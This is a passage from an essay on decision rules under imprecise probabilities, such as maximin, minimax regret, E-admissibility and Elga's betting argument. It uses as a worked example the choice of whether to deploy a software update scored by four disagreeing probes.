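In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a theory that attaches this kind of information to a set of probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theory ranks each probability function by its reliability. They illustrate it with three tennis matches. In the first, we know that the players are equally good. In the second, we know nothing about either player. In the third, we know that one player is much better but not which one, so probabilities near 0 and 1 are more reliable than those in the middle. The update is most like the third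 match, because all but one of its candidates cluster near the top of the scale and the other is far below. A range gives only the lowest and highest values, so it doesn't show that clustering.

For the original update, the report might read: "The weighted average is 0.88. Three candidates give 0.90 to 0.97. The fourth, with a weight of 0.1, gives 0.30. If its weight were anywhere between 0.03 and 0.3, the average would be between 0.75 and 0.93." The report should also state whether the three candidates that agree are separate pieces of evidence or near-copies of one feature. It should list any dropped candidates with their scores, so that nobody can narrow the range unnoticed.

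If the report names the fourth candidate, readers might dismiss it as an outlier. To make this less likely, the report could also state what the probe was trained on and how accurate it was on earlier questions where it disagreed with the others. If it gave low scores to updates whose faults were discovered months later, its 0.30 deserves more attention than its weight suggests. If it gives low scores to anything with unusual formatting, an engineer can reformat the update, run the probe again and see whether the score changes.

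## Choosing a rule when the two errors cost different amounts

A full report on the software update gives the four scores, their weighted average and the dissenting candidate, but a range from 0.30 to 0.97 doesn't settle whether to deploy it. Choosing an action from a set of probabilities requires a decision rule, and the available rules differ most when an unsafe update would do several times as much harm as a safe one would do good.

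### From a set of probabilities to an action

At $L = 1$, where an unsafe update loses as much as a safe one gains, deploying is worth 0.94, 0.88, 0.80 and −0.40 under the four candidates, and not deploying is worth 0. The main rules use these numbers as follows:

- Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better under every candidate. Deploying beats not deploying under the first candidate (0.94 > 0) and loses under the fourth (−0.40 < 0), so both are permissible. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces this rule to Amartya Sen in 1970.
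- E-admissibility permits every option that is best under at least one candidate. The first candidate makes deploying best and the fourth makes not deploying best, so again both are permissible.
- Maximin, the standard name for the worst-case rule, picks the option with the highest worst case. Not deploying wins, because 0 > −0.40.
- A Hurwicz rule mixes the worst and best cases. With equal weights, deploying gets $0.5 \times (-0.40) + 0.5 \times 0.94 = 0.27$, so it wins.
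- Minimax regret picks the option that could fall least far short of the best one. Deploying falls short by at most 0.40 (under the fourth candidate) and not deploying by at most 0.94 (under the first), so deploying wins.

Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same candidate, so it also counts a missed gain as a loss.

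The table applies the rules at five levels of $L$, without the option of a review.

| | $L=0.25$ | $L=1$ | $L=4$ | $L=9$ | $L=99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying, best case | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.70 | −2.0 |
| Deploying, worst case | 0.13 | −0.40 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −69 |
| Logarithmic average | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Don't |
| Linear average | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Don't | Don't |
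| Minimax regret | Deploy | Deploy | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Deploy | Deploy | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Maximin | Deploy | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Deploy | Either | Either | Either | Don't |

With these two options, every rule that gives a definite answer in effect picks one number from the range and treats it as the probability. Maximin uses 0.30, the equal-weight Hurwicz rule uses the midpoint of 0.635, and the averages use 0.88 and 0.93. Minimax regret also switches at 0.635, so its row matches the Hurwicz row. A Hurwicz rule with a weight of only 0.13 on the worst case would reproduce the linear average. Iskandar (2026) says of such rules in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that the decision maker has to justify that weight, and the probes' scores don't justify it.

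Maximality and E-admissibility avoid picking a number, but *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, a forum essay, objects that maximality uses only the ends of the range and so ignores what we know about which probabilities are more plausible. At $L = 4$, three candidates that together have 90% of the weight favour deploying. Maximality says either option is fine, and it would say the same if the fourth candidate had 90% of the weight instead. The rule can be defended as a way to identify decisions that are beyond dispute. It does this at $L = 0.25$ and $L = 99$, but the values in between require a different rule.

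### An option that is never the best

With more than two options, maximality and E-admissibility can permit different choices. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the bets are enough to show the difference. One pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the third pays 2.35 either way.

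Maximin chooses the certain 2.35, because the next-best worst case is 2.28. But the certain payment is never the best option, whatever the probability of heads. Above 0.35, the bet that pays 3 or 2 is worth more, and below 0.4, the bet on tails is worth more. E-admissibility therefore excludes the certain payment, while maximality allows it, because no single alternative beats it across the whole range of probabilities.

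Troffaes then gives a reason to side with E-admissibility. Suppose we choose at random, taking the bet on tails with probability 20% and the 3-or-2 bet with probability 80%. The expected payment is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ on heads and $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.4$ on tails, which is more than 2.35 in both cases. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible option at every probability.

The same thing can happen with the update. Suppose $L = 1$ and a review costs 0.6. Reviewing is worth a candidate's probability of safety, $p$, minus 0.6, which is 0.37 under the first candidate and −0.30 under the fourth. Maximality permits reviewing because neither of the other options beats it under all four candidates. But tossing a fair coin to decide whether to deploy is worth $0.5 \times (2p - 1) = p - 0.5$, which is better than reviewing under every candidate. Few companies would want to toss that coin,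 but the comparison shows that the review costs too much, even though maximality permits it.

A weaker rule, interval dominance, compares only the ranges of value and rules out an option if its best case is below another option's worst case. At $L = 9$ and a review price of 0.2, deploying is worth between −6.0 and 0.70, while a review is worth between 0.10 and 0.77. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance still permits deploying, although a review is better under each of the four candidates. Anyone who compares only the reported ranges can make this mistake, so each score has to be reported with its candidate.

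### Reviewing, and what a review is worth

At a review cost of 0.2, the candidates disagree about the best option only at $L = 1$ and $L = 4$. The next table covers these two levels and adds a higher review cost of 0.5. Its bottom row shows the unanimity rule from the start, which abstains whenever the candidates fall on different sides of 0.5.

| | Price 0.2, $L=1$ | Price 0.2, $L=4$ | Price 0.5, $L=1$ | Price 0.5, $L=4$ |
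|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages | Deploy | Review | Deploy | Deploy |
| Minimax regret | Review | Review | Deploy | Review |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Review | Review | Deploy | Review |
| Maximin | Review | Review | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |
| E-admissibility | Deploy or review | Deploy or review | Deploy or don't | Deploy or don't |
| Maximality | Deploy or review | Deploy or review | Any of the three | Any of the three |
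| Unanimity rule | Review | Review | Review | Review |

With the cheap review, the linear average deploys at $L = 1$, where deploying is worth 0.76 and reviewing 0.68. It reviews at $L = 4$, where deploying is worth 0.40 and reviewing is still worth 0.68. Maximin reviews in both cases, because a review is worth at least 0.10 under every candidate. The rules now differ only at $L = 1$, over whether to spend 0.2 on a review, a much smaller disagreement than before.

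With the more expensive review, the rules disagree again. At $L = 4$, the linear average puts deploying narrowly ahead of the review (0.40 against 0.38). Maximin rejects both, since the review could now be worth as little as −0.20. Minimax regret chooses the review, because it falls short of the best option by at most 0.38, while deploying could fall short by 2.5 and not deploying by 0.85. This seems a sensible compromise to me, but E-admissibility forbids it if only the four scores count, because the review isn't the best option under any of them. If every value between 0.30 and 0.97 counts, E-admissibility permits the review too, because it is the best option at a probability of 0.7, for example. So whether a review is permissible can depend on the philosophical question of whether the values between the candidates belong in the set.

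The value of a perfect review also depends on the rule. Someone using the linear average would pay up to 0.12 for one at $L = 1$, 0.48 at $L = 4$ and 0.88 at $L = 9$. Someone using maximin would pay at most 0.30 at any $L$ above 0.43, which is surprising for the more cautious rule. This is because only 30% of such updates are safe in the worst case, so a review usually ends with nothing to deploy. A company that relies on maximin may therefore neither deploy nor investigate when reviews are expensive.

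Iskandar shows that maximin can also overvalue information, giving it a higher value than it has under any probability in the set. Suppose exactly one of two versions of a program has a backdoor, and running the clean one is worth 1 and running the other is worth 0. One candidate puts the probability that the old version is clean at 0.9, and another puts it at 0.1. Under either candidate, we would run the version more likely to be clean and gain 0.9 on average, so learning which is clean is worth only 0.1. Under maximin, neither choice guarantees an average of more than 0.1, so learning which is clean is worth 0.9. (Allowing a coin toss between the versions reduces this to 0.5, but Iskandar leaves out random choices because organisations often can't make them.) Iskandar recommends reporting a study's value under the chosen rule alongside the range of its values under the individual probabilities,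 so that readers can see how much of the case for the study comes from the rule.

The unanimity rule doesn't account for the cost of a review, so following it can give up a lot. With the weights from the running example, abstaining is worse than deploying at $L = 1$ by only 0.08 when a review costs 0.2, but by 0.38 when a review costs 0.5. A better policy is to abstain only when the candidates disagree about the best action at the actual stakes. That policy still needs another rule to decide whether a disagreement justifies the cost of a review.

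All of this assumes that reviewers find the flaw. If they make the same mistake as the first three candidates and would approve the update despite the flaw, a review only adds a fee to deploying, and its worst case at $L = 1$ is −0.60. Maximin would then rule out even the cheap review.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for making decisions with sets of probabilities is acceptable, so a rational person must have precise probabilities. The argument uses two bets on the same statement, such as "this update is safe". Bet A loses 10 dollars if the update is safe and wins 15 if it isn't. Bet B wins 15 dollars if the update is safe and loses 10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. You know you will be offered both bets, one after the other. Your opinion doesn't change in between, and you care only about the money.

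Bet A is worth taking if the probability of safety is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise probability takes at least one bet. But Bet A is worth −9.25 dollars under the first of the four candidates, and Bet B is worth −2.50 dollars under the fourth. E-admissibility therefore permits refusing A and then refusing B, even though taking both would guarantee 5 dollars. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational, but admits he has no further argument for this premise.

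The bets resemble real decisions. Bet B is like deploying the update, and Bet A is like buying a very generous insurance policy that costs 10 dollars and pays out 25 if the update turns out to be faulty. A guardrail that checks each action separately by its worst case would block both.

Elga considers several repairs. One is to value bets at the midpoint of the range, so that a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the update is safe is worth exactly 63.50 dollars. But it is strange that evidence too poor to fix a probability should fix a price to the cent. The midpoint also doesn't update as a single probability would. A scan that triples the odds of safety moves the midpoint from 0.635 to 0.78, but it would move a probability of 0.635 to 0.84. Another repair is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range, so that you then want Bet B. On that view, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident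 that it will rain, although your choice of coat is not evidence about the weather.

The remaining repairs apply to whole sequences of choices. One would require you to follow a plan, and the other would require your choices taken together to be best under at least one probability in the set. Either would rule out refusing both bets. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs for her whether or not she refused Bet A earlier, so it is hard to see why refusing B should be irrational if she refused A but fine if she accepted it.

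Maximin survives the argument better than Elga first thought. If you use maximin and know that you will keep using it, you can predict how you will respond to Bet B. If you take Bet A, you will then take Bet B, because a certain 5 dollars is better than a worst case of −9.25. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because 0 is better than −2.50. Your choice is therefore between 5 dollars and nothing, so you take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point but adds that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

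Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that this reply requires you to be certain that you will choose rationally later, keep the same opinion and remember your earlier choice. Chandler proves that under these conditions maximin always leads you to take at least one bet, whereas E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit you to refuse both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more broadly that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

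Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise opinions can't look ahead in this way. You might agree on a whim to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day, when you could easily have refused. If your betting is that unstable, you can't predict whether you will take Bet B. Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence rules cope better with this, provided someone can answer Elga's objections to them.

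These objections seem weaker for an automated system than for a person. A program that applies maximin to fixed scores is perfectly predictable, so it can anticipate its own later choices. Its designers can also choose the whole policy in advance. Sally can't, and Chandler notes that she never gets to choose between taking both bets and refusing both. When designers make that choice, even maximality rules out refusing both, because taking both is better by 5 dollars under every candidate. So I think the practical lesson of Elga's argument is to apply the rule to plans rather than single steps. The argument doesn't show that the designers need one precise probability.

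Konek's *Epistemic Conservativity and Imprecise Credence* gives a different defense of imprecision. It treats adopting a credence as a decision whose payoff is the credence's epistemic value. For a class of reasonable ways of scoring that value, a range of Hurwicz rules recommends imprecise credences when the evidence is unspecific, because a precise credence is too risky. This answers the charge that ranges are a failure to make up one's mind. It won't persuade anyone who rejects Hurwicz rules for beliefs, and it doesn't answer Elga's question about which bets to take.

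### Which rule for which decision

The linear average is the natural choice when the weights come from good evidence, such as trusted labels on questions where the candidates disagree. We can test how much the decision depends on the weights by raising the fourth candidate's weight, keeping the others in proportion, until the decision reverses. At $L = 1$, its weight would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.69, so the decision to deploy is fairly robust. At $L = 4$, it would only have to rise to 0.22, and one trusted label that favoured the fourth candidate by 9 to 1 would raise it well above that.

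If the weights come only from the probes' simplicity, which nobody can measure precisely, even 0.22 isn't a comfortable margin. Manski goes further, saying he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He proposes instead making decisions that take every credible hypothesis into account.

Maximin suits cases where the weights are arbitrary, the harm is irreversible and doing nothing loses little. Iskandar gives the example of a regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every probability still compatible with the evidence. Maximin fails if a fourth candidate reacts only to formatting, because it then gives up a gain of at least 0.80 at $L = 1$ for no reason.

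Maximin also doesn't protect against risks on which the candidates agree. If all four give an update 0.88 and $L$ is 5, deploying is worth 0.28 under each of them, so every rule in the table deploys, despite a 12% chance that the update is unsafe. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) address both these risks and disagreement between candidates. They judge a prediction by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, under the least favourable probability in a set. In this example, the worst tenth of outcomes are all unsafe, so deploying would score −5, which is worse than not deploying. A company that can't survive even one failure might want such a rule, while others can account for the severity of a failure in $L$.

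Their method also prevents one bad probe from setting the end of the range for every question, because it builds the set from labelled training examples that resemble the new case. If all the similar examples were safe and the cutoff for plausibility is 0.05, the lowest plausible probability of safety is $0.05^{1/e}$, where $e$ is the examples' total weight. That is 0.97 for a weight of 100, 0.74 for 10 and only 0.22 for 2. Löhr and colleagues report that the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions, with little loss in average performance, in tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning. Its weakness for truth probes is that it relies on correct labels. If reviewers wrongly approved 100 similar updates, the range would be narrow and wrong.

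When both acting and waiting can do harm, maximin loses most of its appeal. In the earlier example of the security patch, a moderate cut in the estimated risk of waiting made maximin favour waiting, while the linear average still favoured installing. Minimax regret doesn't fix this. With the lower estimates, it also favours waiting, because waiting is worse than installing by at most 0.62 (under the first candidate), while installing is worse than waiting by up to 0.65 (under the fourth). The average favours installing unless the fourth candidate's weight is above 0.46. Even rough weights are therefore more useful here than none, provided nobody has a good reason to give the fourth candidate, which dissents from the others, nearly half the weight.

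Minimax regret is at its best when a decision is divisible. Manski considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another treatment to the rest. Maximin still puts everybody on the same treatment, but minimax regret splits them so that the two possible mistakes are equally costly. For the update, the share of machines that should get it is

$$\frac{\text{best case}}{\text{best case} - \text{worst case}}$$

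which is 70% at $L = 1$, 25% at $L = 4$ and 10% at $L = 9$. This looks like the staged rollouts that software companies already use, although their usual reason is to learn from the first machines. It fails if the harm doesn't shrink with the share. A backdoor on a tenth of the machines may let an attacker into all of them.

Repetition helps if failures become visible. Suppose 100 updates have the same four scores, $L$ is 4 and the outcomes are independent once we know which candidate is right. Deploying all of them is worth 85 under the first candidate and −250 under the fourth. Deploying until the first failure is worth about 27 under the first candidate and −3.6 under the fourth. This plan is the best of the three under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 58, compared with 250 for deploying everything and 85 for deploying nothing. The maximin choice is still to deploy nothing,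 because −3.6 is below 0. Deploying everything has a higher linear average than stopping at the first failure, 40 against about 15, but a plan that updates the weights after each outcome would do better than either.

If failures stay hidden, the stopping plan amounts to deploying everything, and nobody can tell from the outcomes which candidate is right, whichever rule they use. At $L = 4$, a review at 0.2 is then the better choice for each update under every rule that gives a definite answer, as long as the reviewers can find the failures that deployment doesn't reveal.
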